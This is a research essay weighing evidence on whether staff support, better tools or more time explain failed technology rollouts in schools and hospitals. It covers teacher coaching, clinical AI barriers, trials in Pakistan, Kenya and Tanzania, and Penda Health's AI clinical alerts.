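The gap between 0.49 SD and 0.18 SD suggests that improvements in practice only partly carry over to outcomes. Among the studies that measured both, a 1 SD greater improvement in teaching was associated with a 0.21 SD greater gain in test scores. That estimate rests on 16 research projects and is imprecise, but if it is roughly right, teaching has to improve a great deal before pupils learn noticeably more.

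Larger coaching programmes had smaller effects. Those with fewer than 100 teachers improved teaching by 0.63 SD and achievement by 0.28 SD, compared with 0.34 SD and 0.10 SD for larger ones. The median pupil would rise to about the 61st percentile in a small programme and the 54th in a large one. Kraft and colleagues point out that small programmes often worked with teachers who had volunteered and tailored coaching to their schools, while large ones had to recruit many coaches, standardise the coaching and work with less interested teachers. In one literacy programme, researchers made coaching easier to expand by holding it less often, using research assistants as coaches and replacing face-to-face feedback with written comments, but the new version had no effect.

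Publication bias may explain some of the difference, because journals are less likely to print small studies that find no effect. When Kraft and colleagues adjusted for missing studies, the overall effect on achievement fell from 0.18 SD to 0.14 SD, which suggests that this bias explains only part of the result. A district should still plan for an effect closer to 0.10 SD than 0.28 SD.

Kraft and colleagues found no sign that more hours of coaching produced larger gains. Programmes that paired coaching with group training had achievement gains 0.12 SD larger than those that did not, but these comparisons are between different studies, many of which did not report hours. Coaching cost $3,300 to $5,200 per teacher in an analysis of three schools. With 25 pupils per teacher, that is $132 to $208 per pupil, more than many school systems would pay for the software the coaching was meant to support.

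### What stands in the way of AI in clinics

Research on AI has focused on listing barriers. *AI-Enabled Digital Health Tool Implementation in Clinical Practice Settings* (Gilbert, Gacad and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest summary, an umbrella review of 22 reviews published up to July 2025 that together cover 706 studies. Almost 93% of those studies appear in only one of the reviews, so the same evidence is rarely counted twice. Two researchers independently sorted each reported barrier into CFIR's categories.

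The table lists the barriers most relevant to the case for support. The counts are from Gilbert and colleagues, and the last column is inferred from their descriptions.

| Barrier | Reviews naming it, out of 22 | Who could most directly act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lack skill or confidence with AI | 15 | Buyer, through support |
| Too little advantage over current practice | 13 | Provider |
| Poor data, poor upkeep or an awkward interface | 13 | Provider |
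| Unclear laws and liability | 13 | Lawmakers and regulators |
| Too little training and information | 12 | Buyer, through support |
| Poor fit with local patients, tasks or settings | 12 | Provider and buyer |
| Poor fit with workflows and existing systems | 12 | Buyer and provider |
| Little evidence of clinical benefit | 11 | Provider and researchers |
| No time to learn the tool or fix problems | 6 | Buyer, through support |

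Training, coaching and protected time could ease three of these nine barriers. A hospital could provide all of this support and still have a tool that does not suit its patients or has no proven benefit. The number of reviews that report a barrier is a poor guide to its importance. A shortage of time appears in only six reviews, but it may do more damage than a lack of confidence, which is easier to ask about in a questionnaire.

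None of the 22 reviews named staff motivation as a determinant. In *The GenAI Divide*, by contrast, business respondents ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest obstacle. Gilbert and colleagues warn that motivation may be missing because of how they extracted the data or the words the reviews used, so its absence is not enough to conclude that clinicians are always willing.

Research has also found barriers that the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) does not fully capture. Clinicians often cannot see how an AI tool reached its answer. A model trained on one population may do worse on another, and it needs monitoring and updating after it goes into use. It can be unclear who is responsible when a tool's advice harms a patient. Staff worry about losing their jobs or skills, relying on the tool too much, and losing human contact with patients. When a tool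 disagrees with a clinician's judgement, the clinician may become less sure of the diagnosis.

The need for upkeep is probably the most important of these additions for a buyer. A clinical guideline stays the same until someone revises it, but an AI model's accuracy can decline as the patients or the hospital's records change, so staff may have learned to trust a tool that is no longer reliable. Other items on the list, such as fears for jobs and worries about data security, are hardly unique to AI. Gilbert and colleagues write that many of their determinants have not appeared with other digital health tools, but the only source they cite for this is a review of electronic consultations for diabetes.

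The 22 reviews varied in quality, with nine meeting every applicable criterion on a standard checklist and four meeting half. Gilbert and colleagues state that five reviews scored 60% or lower and that leaving these out did not change their conclusions. Their table shows eight such reviews, so the check may have left out too few. The checklist covers how well the reviewers worked, so a careful review of weak studies can still get full marks. Only two of the reviews are mainly about chatbots or large language models, the kind of AI that many institutions are now buying.

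### Do strategies that target barriers work?

Much of this research consists of asking staff what got in the way, or what they expect will. For instance, *Barriers and Facilitators to AI Implementation in Intensive Care Units in China* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, August 2026) reports interviews with 11 nurse managers. Cost and complexity were rated as strong barriers, and leadership and staff training as helpful. But the paper lists experience with or exposure to AI tools for only three of the 11, so some of these barriers may be predictions.

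The evidence on tools already in clinics is not much stronger. In *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies and judged 32 of the 37 non-randomised ones to have a serious or critical risk of bias. Twenty themes appeared both as barriers and as things that helped. That is plausible, since integration with a hospital's systems can help or hinder depending on how well it is done. But it means a manager who knows that a theme matters still doesn't know what to do about it.

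A reported barrier may not be what is stopping people. Nurses who say they need more training may still ignore the software after they are trained if its warnings are usually wrong. Evaluators can find out by removing the barrier in some places, leaving it in others, and comparing the results.

Researchers have often used a method called tailored implementation with clinical guidelines. They first find out what stops staff from following a guideline, then choose a strategy to address it. Cochrane's *Do strategies that address specific problems in healthcare improve professional practice* gives the example of nurses in a busy clinic who find a guideline too long to use in short appointments. A tailored strategy might give them a one-page visual summary or an electronic prompt, rather than just sending them the guideline. Most tailored strategies in the review's trials were forms of support,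 such as training sessions, educational materials and feedback on performance.

McHugh, Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice*, reviewed 79 randomised trials for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. Compared with untailored strategies, tailored ones raised the odds that staff followed recommended practice by a factor of 1.49 (likely range 1.26 to 1.75). Staff who followed a guideline 50% of the time would then follow it about 60% of the time, and those who followed it 20% of the time would follow it about 27% of the time. Compared with no strategy, tailored ones raised the odds by a factor of 1.34, which is equivalent to moving from 50% to 57%.

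Oddly, tailoring looks better when compared with another strategy than with no strategy. The two figures come from different sets of trials, so this could be due to which guidelines and clinics each set happened to include. McHugh and colleagues have moderate confidence in the comparison with untailored strategies and describe the improvement as slight. The result has also barely changed in a decade. The factor was 1.56 in the previous edition, and the update added 52 trials and dropped only five.

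These trials measured what staff did, which benefits patients only if the recommended practice works. The 2015 edition of *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* also found no evidence on whether tailoring is worth its cost, and too little on how to identify barriers or choose the important ones.

The European project Tailored Implementation for Chronic Diseases set out to find methods for tailoring implementation strategies, with trials in five countries. Its Norwegian team worked on care for elderly people with depression. *Tailoring interventions to implement recommendations for the treatment of elderly patients* reports that the team identified 352 factors that could affect whether six recommendations were followed, and prioritized 99 of them. The trial that followed covered 80 municipalities with nearly 1,000 family doctors. *A tailored intervention to implement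 guideline recommendations for elderly patients with depression* reports that the strategy was unlikely to have had more than a modest effect.

In England, the same project tried to get primary care teams to follow a guideline on obesity. The researchers studied the barriers in detail, but their strategy still failed. In *Cluster randomised trial of a tailored intervention*, they single out how hard it is to know which of the many barriers matter most. They also suggest that future strategies try to address time pressure, financial disincentives and administrative constraints. If they are right, the missing investment was in staff time and the organisation of work, which a training session cannot supply. That would fit the economists' case for complementary investment, but the trial did not test it.

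Evidence on digital tools is thinner. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for digital health implementation in chronic disease care* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials and other controlled studies of ways to get clinicians to use tools such as reminders, decision support and telemedicine. The strategies, which included training, feedback, prompts and involving patients, improved implementation by an average of 2 percentage points. The improvement disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed the studies at high risk of bias, which left seven. Training improved implementation by 3 points, but all four studies behind that figure had a high risk of bias.

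The averages are hard to interpret because the researchers used a relative difference for studies without starting figures, so a rise from 50% to 55% in those studies would count as 10 points instead of 5. The three studies that measured patients' outcomes and the two that measured services found no clear benefit, though five studies could easily miss a small one.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hospitals should tailor their strategies to local circumstances. Their results cannot support this advice, because none of the studies they found focused on tailoring. The guideline trials are better evidence for tailoring, and they suggest a small gain. A hospital that surveys its nurses and finds they want more training has a reasonable guess about what to fix. It could test that guess at low cost on half its wards first.

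## Three other explanations for failed rollouts

A hospital that asks its nurses what stops them from using its sepsis software assumes that patients would benefit if the nurses used it more, but the software may not work. The rollout may also burden nurses more than any amount of training can make up for, or the hospital may be judging the result years too soon. Each of these explanations has serious defenders, and each would lead a buyer to spend its money differently.

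The Los Angeles iPad programme fits all three explanations, as well as the one that teachers lacked support. The district rushed out an unfinished product with little training and cancelled the programme in its second school year.

### The tool does not work

In *Written Testimony* for a US Senate hearing in January 2026, the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath argued against classroom screens in general. He wrote that pupils who spend more time on them learn less, mainly because the design of digital platforms encourages quick switching between tasks, rather than because of poor teaching, unmotivated pupils or a shortage of devices. Pupils who check and scroll in their free time do the same when the screen shows schoolwork, which Horvath attributes to conditioning rather than a lack of discipline. If he is right, better-trained teachers could do little about it. Education Week reported that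 he also told the senators it made no difference who had bought the device.

Some of Horvath's evidence is weaker than it looks. His main table gives an effect of −0.13 SD for educational technology overall, −0.30 SD for programmes that give every pupil a laptop, and +0.10 SD for intelligent tutoring systems, which adapt to each pupil's answers. He calculated these figures by subtracting 0.42 SD, his benchmark for ordinary teaching, from the published effects of 0.29, 0.12 and 0.52 SD. But a study with a comparison group has usually already compared the technology with ordinary teaching, so the subtraction counts ordinary teaching twice. The same subtraction would turn the 0.18 SD gain from teacher coaching into a loss of 0.24 SD. Some of the underlying studies may have measured only pupils' progress over time, which does need an allowance for ordinary teaching, but Horvath makes the same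 deduction from all of them.

Horvath's case does not depend on that table. A gain of 0.12 SD is modest for a programme that buys every pupil a laptop. He also reports that readers understood texts 0.16 SD less well on screen than on paper. That figure is an average over 377 studies and needed no adjustment. His international comparisons, in which pupils who use computers more at school score lower, are less convincing, because schools may give struggling pupils more computer time.

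He wants the federal government to pay for educational technology only if independent, replicated trials have shown that pupils learn more with it, and to apply the same rule when schools renew a contract. The psychologist Jean Twenge goes further in *Why are math and reading test scores down*, arguing that schools should stop giving tablets and laptops to elementary pupils. A coalition of education and library groups defended federal support for school technology in a letter to the committee, published by CoSN (2026), an association of school technology leaders.

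In medicine, software may change what clinicians do without making patients healthier. *Effectiveness of electronic guideline-based implementation systems in ambulatory care settings*, a 2009 review of software that gives clinicians treatment guidelines, found no evidence of an effect on patients' outcomes and mixed evidence on the care they received. Few of the studies had measured patients' outcomes, so the software may have had unmeasured benefits. Since the 1980s, hospitals have used programs that advise on clinical decisions, yet *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) still described their effects on patients and costs as partly unknown. A hospital that doubts its program might do better to spend the training budget on a trial of it.

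### The rollout asks too much of staff

Other critics accept that a tool may work but doubt that the institution can absorb it. Development economists call it "premature load bearing" when organisations have to take on overly complex tasks too soon. Public school systems are often in this position. In a lecture on technology in education, the economist Karthik Muralidharan (2021) said that public schools do especially poorly at managing staff. He noted that a World Bank database listed 160 attempts to improve school management in 84 countries, with very little evidence on whether they worked.

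Training has the same weakness. *Teacher Professional Development around the World* (Popova, Evans and colleagues, 2019) compares 139 government-funded training programmes in 14 countries with programmes that research has found effective. The government-funded programmes gave teachers fewer incentives to take part, fewer chances to practise and less follow-up in the classroom. Popova and colleagues' 2018 presentation, *Global Landscape of In-service Teacher Professional Development Programs*, cites a literacy programme in northern Uganda that worked well when a non-governmental organisation ran it.

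Those who believe in support can reply that governments bought the wrong kind of training. The disagreement is about why follow-up is missing. A ministry that forgot to budget for classroom visits can add them next year, but telling a ministry to provide more support doesn't help if it has nobody qualified to make the visits. Coaching has smaller effects in larger programmes, which suggests that the problem is not confined to poor countries.

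One remedy is to design the tool around what staff already do. Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 70 randomised trials of systems that advise clinicians about individual patients. They concluded that an effective system "must minimise the effort required by clinicians" to receive its advice and act on it. Systems that provided advice automatically succeeded in 75% of cases, and none succeeded if clinicians had to go and look for it. Four features predicted success:

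- the advice appeared automatically as part of the clinician's normal work
- it recommended an action and did not just assess the patient
- it arrived when and where the clinician was making the decision
- a computer generated it

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice. Kawamoto and colleagues also checked whether systems came with conventional education for clinicians, but this was not among the four predictors. They counted a system as successful if it improved what clinicians did, which does not necessarily mean that patients did better. The systems also differed in many ways, so the four features may not have caused all of the difference in success.

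The physician David Bates said in HealthExec's *HCLF* that if a system's advice arrives at the wrong moment, "users will just ignore it". His "ten commandments" for such systems include speed and fitting into the user's workflow. AI scribes, which write up a doctor's conversations with patients, seem to meet both requirements. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) found that they quickly reached nearly all eligible physicians in one large health network.

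Another remedy is to teach pupils directly with software. In *Disrupting Education*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian tested software in India that matched lessons to each pupil's level, which is hard for a teacher to do when levels vary widely within a class. In *Adapting for scale*, Muralidharan and Singh (2025) note that many programmes that work in small trials fail when they grow, so they fitted the software into public schools' timetables to suit the schools as they were.

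Bypassing teachers can backfire, though. Beg, Lucas and colleagues tested both remedies in Pakistan for *Engaging Teachers with Technology Increased Achievement, Bypassing Teachers Did Not* (2019). Pupils did better when teachers showed short videos to the class, but worse when the pupils had similar material on their own tablets. Beg and colleagues still think heavy retraining is unrealistic for most governments in poorer countries, because it has typically worked only under closer supervision than those governments can provide. Teachers in their trials had two days of training.

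Fitting a tool to existing work may also limit what it can achieve. Factory owners who connected an electric motor to their old shafts asked little of their workers but missed the gains from rearranging the factory.

### The verdict comes too early

Robert Wachter, an American physician, is the best-known advocate of patience. He led the review of hospital computing in England that produced *Making IT work* (National Advisory Group on Health Information Technology in England, 2016). The report warned that cost savings "may take 10 years or more to emerge" and that the delay could tempt the health service into "destructive impatience". It asked regulators to tolerate some slowdown in work after a hospital switches to electronic records, but no loss of patient safety.

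According to the review, the benefits depend on changes in both the technology and the way staff work. The technology has to improve, as suppliers respond to users and new companies solve particular problems. Staff also have to work out better routines instead of copying their paper ones onto a screen. The review found that this usually took about a decade in other industries. Digital Health, a trade publication, quoted Wachter as saying that the lag between computers and productivity "always goes away", and that he expected it to last about 15 years in health care, of which five had passed.

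The history of computers in English family practice fits his view. Family doctors began using them in the 1980s, and almost every practice had electronic records by the mid-2000s. The government at first paid half the cost for some practices and later paid all of it. An evaluation after three years would have found that only 150 practices had joined the scheme. But this history shows how long doctors took to adopt the records, and patients' health may have followed a different course.

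England's national programme for hospital records failed despite running for nine years, so time alone was evidently not enough. The government launched it in 2002, planned to invest £12.4 billion, and closed it in 2011 after spending about £6.4 billion. According to the review, it failed because it was too centralised, neglected clinicians and moved too quickly. The review therefore recommended that hospitals that were ready go first while others spent several years preparing.

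Fewer people recommend waiting before evaluating rollouts in schools. In *Timing and Duration of Exposure in Evaluations of Social Programs*, King and Behrman (2009) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how long social programmes in general should run before evaluating them. A school that tests pupils a few months after a software launch may be measuring how well teachers cope with something new.

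The danger is that the promised payoff keeps being postponed. KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), which introduces a podcast with Wachter, suggests that people expected electronic records to transform medicine when the records "could only lay the foundation". In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), Wachter sees signs that health care has learned from its mistakes with those records. Both may be true. But if the benefit of one technology can always be expected from the next, no one can show that the promise has failed unless someone names a date, as Wachter did with his 15 years.

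### What each explanation predicts

Buyers can respond to a disappointing rollout by changing the support, the time they allow, the tool, or the kind of technology. The table shows what should happen to outcomes in each case. Some entries are inferences from the arguments above, because few people who make those arguments have spelled out every case.

| Situation | If staff lack support | If the tool does not work | If the rollout asks too much of staff | If the verdict comes too early |
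|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, more support | Clear gain, larger than from support alone | More use, but no gain beyond what support alone achieves | Gain in small trials that shrinks or vanishes at scale | Little gain at first, perhaps a faster one later |
| Same tool, more years | No gain unless the buyer keeps investing in practice | No gain, and use may fall | No gain while the extra work remains | Gain after a dip, perhaps a decade or more after launch |
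| Better tool, same support | Small gain, because practice has not changed | Clear gain | Gain only if the new tool takes less effort | Slow gain, because staff have to learn again |
| More capable AI, no support | More use, but little gain | Gain if the AI does this particular job well | Gain if the AI removes work or reaches pupils and patients directly | Little gain at first, perhaps a shorter wait than with older technology |

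Adding support is the most direct way to tell whether a rollout failed because the tool was weak or because people lacked support, provided that the comparison includes a group that gets support without the tool.

It is harder to tell whether failed rollouts only need more time. A hospital that keeps its records system for ten years will probably also train staff, install upgrades and redesign some of its work, so any improvement could come from the support or from the extra time. Wachter said that the productivity lag disappears only if people start to change the way they work, according to Digital Health's *Wachter ‘purdahed’ but says CCIOs essential*. His view fits the case for support and adds a claim about how long the change takes.

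The prediction for a better tool depends on what "better" means. Software that detects sepsis more accurately but needs nurses to enter more data would be an improvement to someone who thinks the old software was weak, but a step backwards to someone who thinks the nurses were already overloaded.

Whether AI can do some of the work of adapting is still an open question. Wachter and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2023), asked whether generative AI in health care might "partly obviate the need" for new skills and processes. If it did, the oldest argument for complementary investment would be much weaker. Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos (2025), in *Education Technology*, give a reason for doubt. They reviewed evidence from developing countries and found that results depended much more on how people used a tool than on which tool they bought.

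The four explanations overlap more than the table suggests, and no proponent of any of them recommends what Los Angeles did with its iPads. Horvath exempts adaptive practice in basic skills and remedial teaching from his criticism of screens, and Muralidharan and Singh fitted this kind of software into Indian school timetables. Kawamoto and colleagues want systems to demand less of clinicians, but they also found direct experimental evidence for giving clinicians regular feedback on their performance, which is a form of support.

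All four explanations also support starting small. Horvath wants trials before any large deployment, Muralidharan and Singh adapted their software before expanding it, and the National Advisory Group on Health Information Technology in England wanted hospitals to join in stages. People who hold these explanations would disagree about how long to wait for results. If a hospital tests its software for six months and finds no benefit, someone who suspects the tool is weak would cancel the contract. Wachter would expect to learn little from so short a test, but a hospital that followed his advice could spend ten years paying for software that never worked.

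## Does support for staff change what the same technology achieves?

Very few researchers in schools or hospitals have compared staff who have only the tool, only the support, both, and neither. Most studies lack a tool-only group or a support-only group, and many lack both, so buyers have to guess how the missing groups would have done.

### Videos and tablets in Pakistan

The two trials by Beg and colleagues in Punjab, Pakistan, resemble a test of support for teachers. The provincial government had short videos of expert teachers explaining mathematics and science topics from the official curriculum, with quiz questions and animations. In eighth grade, it put a 40-inch television in each classroom and gave teachers a tablet for showing the videos on it. In sixth grade, it gave pupils their own tablets with similar videos. Their science teachers also had tablets, but no way to show anything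 to the whole class.

After at most four months, eighth-grade pupils in classes with screens scored 0.30 SD higher than pupils in comparison schools, who had improved by 0.49 SD. The classes with screens therefore learned about 60% more. Sixth-grade pupils with their own tablets scored 0.43 SD lower than pupils in comparison schools after about three months. The comparison pupils had improved by 0.45 SD, so the pupils with tablets learned almost nothing.

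Teachers in both trials had two days of training, one on the equipment and one on using it in lessons, so the amount of training cannot explain the opposite results. Beg and colleagues explain them by splitting a tool's effect into two parts. If *A* is achievement, *x* is the equipment, *e* is the effort that teachers and pupils make, and achievement depends on both through a function *f*, then

d*A*/d*x* = ∂*f*/∂*x* + (∂*f*/∂*e*) × (d*e*/d*x*)

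The total effect on pupils combines what they learn directly from the videos (∂*f*/∂*x*) with what they gain or lose because the equipment changes how people work. Teachers with a screen watched the videos with their class, saw which explanations held pupils' attention, and could copy the presenter's methods in the rest of the lesson. The average school opened only 39% of the videos, about 11 hours of viewing, so it is plausible that much of the gain came from better teaching between videos. Gains were also larger in schools where a teacher had less experience and so probably had more to learn from the presenters.

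The pupils' tablets probably reduced effort. Pupils could also use them for games and films, and teachers could not see what each pupil was watching. About 40% of the mothers and 25% of the fathers had no formal schooling, so many would have struggled to help with the lessons at home. Peru's laptop programme had also given children devices without improving their test scores.

The videos may have worked because the government involved teachers, but the two trials also differed in other ways. They took place in different grades and different schools, and the tablets arrived two months later than the screens. A television that everyone watches is also a different tool from a tablet on which a child can play games. The trials were fairly small, with 30 schools getting screens and 19 getting tablets. When Beg and colleagues controlled only for pupils' earlier scores and how they had drawn the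 sample, the gain from the screens was 0.26 SD and fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Neither trial can show whether the equipment and the training made each other more effective, because no school got one without the other. Beg and colleagues justify testing them together on the grounds that technology alone and materials alone had often failed in earlier studies. They also cite an American experiment in which teachers who got lesson materials and support in using them did better than teachers who got only the materials. That is evidence that support adds something to a tool, but the support might have helped just as much without the materials.

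The screens cost much less than the tablets, which makes the choice between them easier. Beg and colleagues estimate that, at scale, the screens cost $9 per pupil and the tablets $131. J-PAL's *Improving Student Learning through Classroom Technology Adoption in Pakistan*, a summary by a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, puts the screens at $11 per pupil across 1,000 schools and $31 across 100. The government had planned to give tablets to more schools, but dropped the plan when it saw the results.

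### Devices on top of coaching in Kenya

The Primary Math and Reading Initiative (PRIMR) was a pilot by Kenya's education ministry, run by the research institute RTI International with American aid money. Teachers got training, regular visits from coaches and detailed plans for each lesson, and every pupil got a textbook. In 2013, RTI tested whether electronic devices could improve the programme in Kisumu county. One group of schools got tablets for the coaches, another got tablets for the teachers, and a third got e-readers for the pupils. A comparison group got neither PRIMR nor devices.

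Lang'o, Kwayumba and Koko report in *Case Study* that reading improved by 0.47 SD with tablets for teachers, 0.44 SD with tablets for coaches and 0.35 SD with e-readers. But the teachers with tablets also had five days of training in January and four more in each of May and August, and coaches and programme staff visited them at least twice a month. No school in Kisumu got PRIMR without a device, so the trial could not separate the effect of the devices from that of the training and visits.

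Piper, Zuilkowski and colleagues (2016), in *Does technology improve reading outcomes?*, found no significant difference between these gains and those from PRIMR without devices. Piper, Jepkemei and colleagues (2015), in *Kenya's ICT policy in practice*, also found none among the three kinds of device. The simplest reading is that the coached programme produced nearly all the gains, so a school system with a limited budget should pay for that first.

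This evidence is good enough to put the burden of proof on people who favour the devices, but it does not show that the devices were useless. The figure for PRIMR without devices came from outside the Kisumu trial, so that comparison was not randomised. Researchers also assigned whole zones to each group, and there were only eight zones, two per group. By luck alone, both zones with teacher tablets would beat both comparison zones about one time in six. Staff at RTI developed the tablet software, ran the programme and evaluated it, so they had reason to find that the devices worked. This makes their negative conclusion more believable.

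Devices may also have helped in ways that a reading test would not measure. Teachers preferred the tablet to carrying bulky lesson plans, and the software recorded how each pupil was doing. According to RTI International's *Kenya Primary Math and Reading (PRIMR) Initiative*, tablets for coaches were the most cost-effective use of devices, probably because one coach serves many classrooms. Kenya then planned to give tablets to all 1,056 coaches in its public and informal schools. It makes sense to give devices first to the people who support teachers.

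Lang'o and colleagues also report that pupils read more words per minute where coaches observed lessons more often. The visits may have helped, but coaches may also have visited the best-run or easiest-to-reach schools more often.

Another PRIMR trial, which involved no devices, compared three packages of support. *Identifying the essential ingredients to literacy and numeracy improvement* (Piper, Zuilkowski and colleagues, 2018) tested training and coaching alone, with a textbook for every pupil, and with both textbooks and structured lesson plans. Two of the three packages raised scores. The full package worked best and, although it cost the most, gave the most learning for the money. If lesson plans and textbooks count as tools, training and coaching were less effective alone than with good tools.

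The trial did not include schools with books or lesson plans but no coaching. The closest evidence is an earlier Kenyan trial in which extra textbooks raised scores only for the strongest pupils. Piper and colleagues think those books may have been too difficult, and PRIMR rewrote its own books to match what first and second graders could read. PRIMR's better results could therefore be due to the coaching, the better books or both.

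### Grants and bonuses in Tanzania

*Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) reports the trial that comes closest to a full test of complementarity. The researchers randomly assigned 350 Tanzanian schools to get grants, bonuses for teachers whose pupils did well, both, or neither. After two years, the grants alone had no effect on test scores, and the bonuses alone had perhaps helped a little. Schools that got both gained significantly more than the two separate effects added together, which is what complementarity requires.

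The result supports the economists' theory more than it supports spending on training. A grant is money for supplies rather than a technology, and a bonus gives teachers a reason to work differently but doesn't teach them how. If the grants failed mainly because teachers had no reason to use the money well, a course on how to use it might have failed too. The trial shows that a resource that is worthless by itself can be valuable alongside something else. It doesn't show whether software needs to be combined with training, coaching, money or supervision.

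The table applies the complementarity test to the school trials. Here the grants count as the tool and the bonuses as the support, which is a loose use of both terms.

| Trial | Tool only | Support only | Both | Can it show complementarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, classroom screens | No such group | No such group | +0.30 SD | No |
| Pakistan, pupils' tablets | No such group | No such group | −0.43 SD | No |
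| Kenya, devices with PRIMR | No such group | Not significantly different from both | +0.35 to +0.47 SD | No, but the devices seem to have added little |
| Tanzania, grants and bonuses | No effect | Some evidence of a gain | More than the sum of the two | Yes, though not for technology |

### Three hospitals and one kind of software

A comparison of hospitals is more alarming. In the 2000s, many American hospitals had doctors start typing orders for drugs and tests into software instead of writing them by hand, to prevent errors from bad handwriting and wrong doses. Three children's hospitals installed such systems from the same supplier, Cerner, and measured deaths before and after.

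| Hospital | Patients studied | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children arriving from other hospitals | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Seattle | Children in intensive care | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Stanford | Nearly all inpatients | 1.01 per 100 discharges | 0.72 per 100 discharges |

The Pittsburgh figures come from Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*. Thirty-nine of 1,394 children died in the 13 months before the hospital introduced the system, and 36 of 548 died in the five months after. At the old rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died. Even allowing for how ill the children were, the odds of death were about three times as high as before.

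The Pittsburgh hospital had switched over completely in six days. Before then, staff could order drugs for a critically ill child who was still on the way. With the new software, they could not enter orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Typing an order also took longer than writing one by hand, and the intensive care unit had no ready-made sets of common orders. Around the same time, the hospital moved its drug supplies to a central pharmacy, so nurses had to wait longer for them.

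Seattle's intensive care unit had standard sets of orders ready when it launched computerized order entry. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found no significant change in deaths and credited careful design, implementation and support. The children's hospital at Stanford switched to computerized order entry in November 2007, two years after the Pittsburgh results were published. Longhurst, Parast and colleagues (2010), in *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate Associated With Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, reported that the hospital's adjusted mortality rate fell by 20%.

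The three studies that advocates of preparation often cite together cannot establish that preparation caused the difference in deaths, because each compared one hospital only with its own past. The Pittsburgh account still shows how a badly planned rollout can put patients at risk.

The five months studied after Pittsburgh's launch were mostly winter, when respiratory infections fill children's wards, while the 13 months before it covered every season. In 2005, Stanford had introduced a rapid response team, which rushes to patients who are getting worse, and researchers there had credited it with an 18% fall in deaths before the hospital changed how doctors ordered drugs. The fall in deaths that Longhurst and colleagues reported could also have been anywhere from about 1% to 40%.

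The hospitals also studied different patients. Children arriving by ambulance or helicopter are the most likely to die if a drug comes ten minutes late, so a delay that killed some of them might not show up in figures for all of Stanford's inpatients. Seattle's numbers were so small that they fit either a modest rise or a large fall in deaths. Three hospitals are also too few to separate the effect of preparation from the effects of their many other differences.

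A stronger study would have introduced the software to hospitals or wards in random order and compared those that had it with those still waiting. Without such a study, the most useful evidence is the detail of what went wrong in Pittsburgh. By rehearsing an emergency admission on the new system before the launch, a hospital can discover without a trial that its staff can no longer order drugs for a child in an ambulance. The fix is to change the software or the registration routine, because training would not let doctors enter an order that the system blocks.

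### Penda Health: coaching clinicians to act on AI alerts

The most detailed account of supporting staff with generative AI comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. Penda and the supplier of its electronic patient records built AI Consult, a program that checks a clinician's notes and decisions for mistakes. Penda then studied the program with OpenAI.

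An early version of the program, from February 2024, gave advice when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt it to run automatically. When a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the program sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that clinicians can ignore, and a red pop-up marks a serious concern that they must acknowledge before continuing, though they still make every decision.

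*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda gave the program to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. The program also ran silently for the other half, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Korom and colleagues call a visit "left in red" if the last check in any category was red.

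In the first month, February 2025, clinicians had initial training but no organised follow-up. The share of visits left in red started at 35–40% in both groups, and clinicians who could see the alerts did only slightly better than those who could not. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and judged most of them to be good advice that clinicians were not taking.

From March, Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment, meaning continuing work after launch to get staff to use a tool well. It had three parts:

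- Colleagues who used the program well explained its strengths and limits, and coached others one-to-one.
- Managers tracked how often each clinician left visits in red and contacted those who needed help.
- Penda told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues, and publicly recognised those who did well.

The coaching changed routines as well as attitudes. Some clinicians had been writing up their notes after sending the patient to collect medicines, too late for a warning about the prescription to help. Coaches asked them to write notes during the visit. By the end of the study in mid-April, clinicians with the program left 20% of visits in red, while the rate for the others stayed at about 40%.

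Independent doctors who did not know which clinicians had the program then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The table gives the reduction in errors among clinicians with the program compared with those without it. Brackets show the likely range for each figure, and a negative number means more errors.

| Type of error | Training only (February) | Active deployment (March to mid-April) |
|---|---|---|
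| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that active deployment was a key to success. It probably helped, since telling clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved could plausibly lead them to resolve more. But the figures support the claim less firmly than the researchers suggest.

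The ranges overlap for every type of error. Based on these ranges, if the program worked equally well in both periods, a gap as large as the one for treatment errors would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The figure is about 18% for diagnosis and about 4% for history-taking, the only difference that would be unusual by chance. Errors in choosing tests fell slightly less under active deployment.

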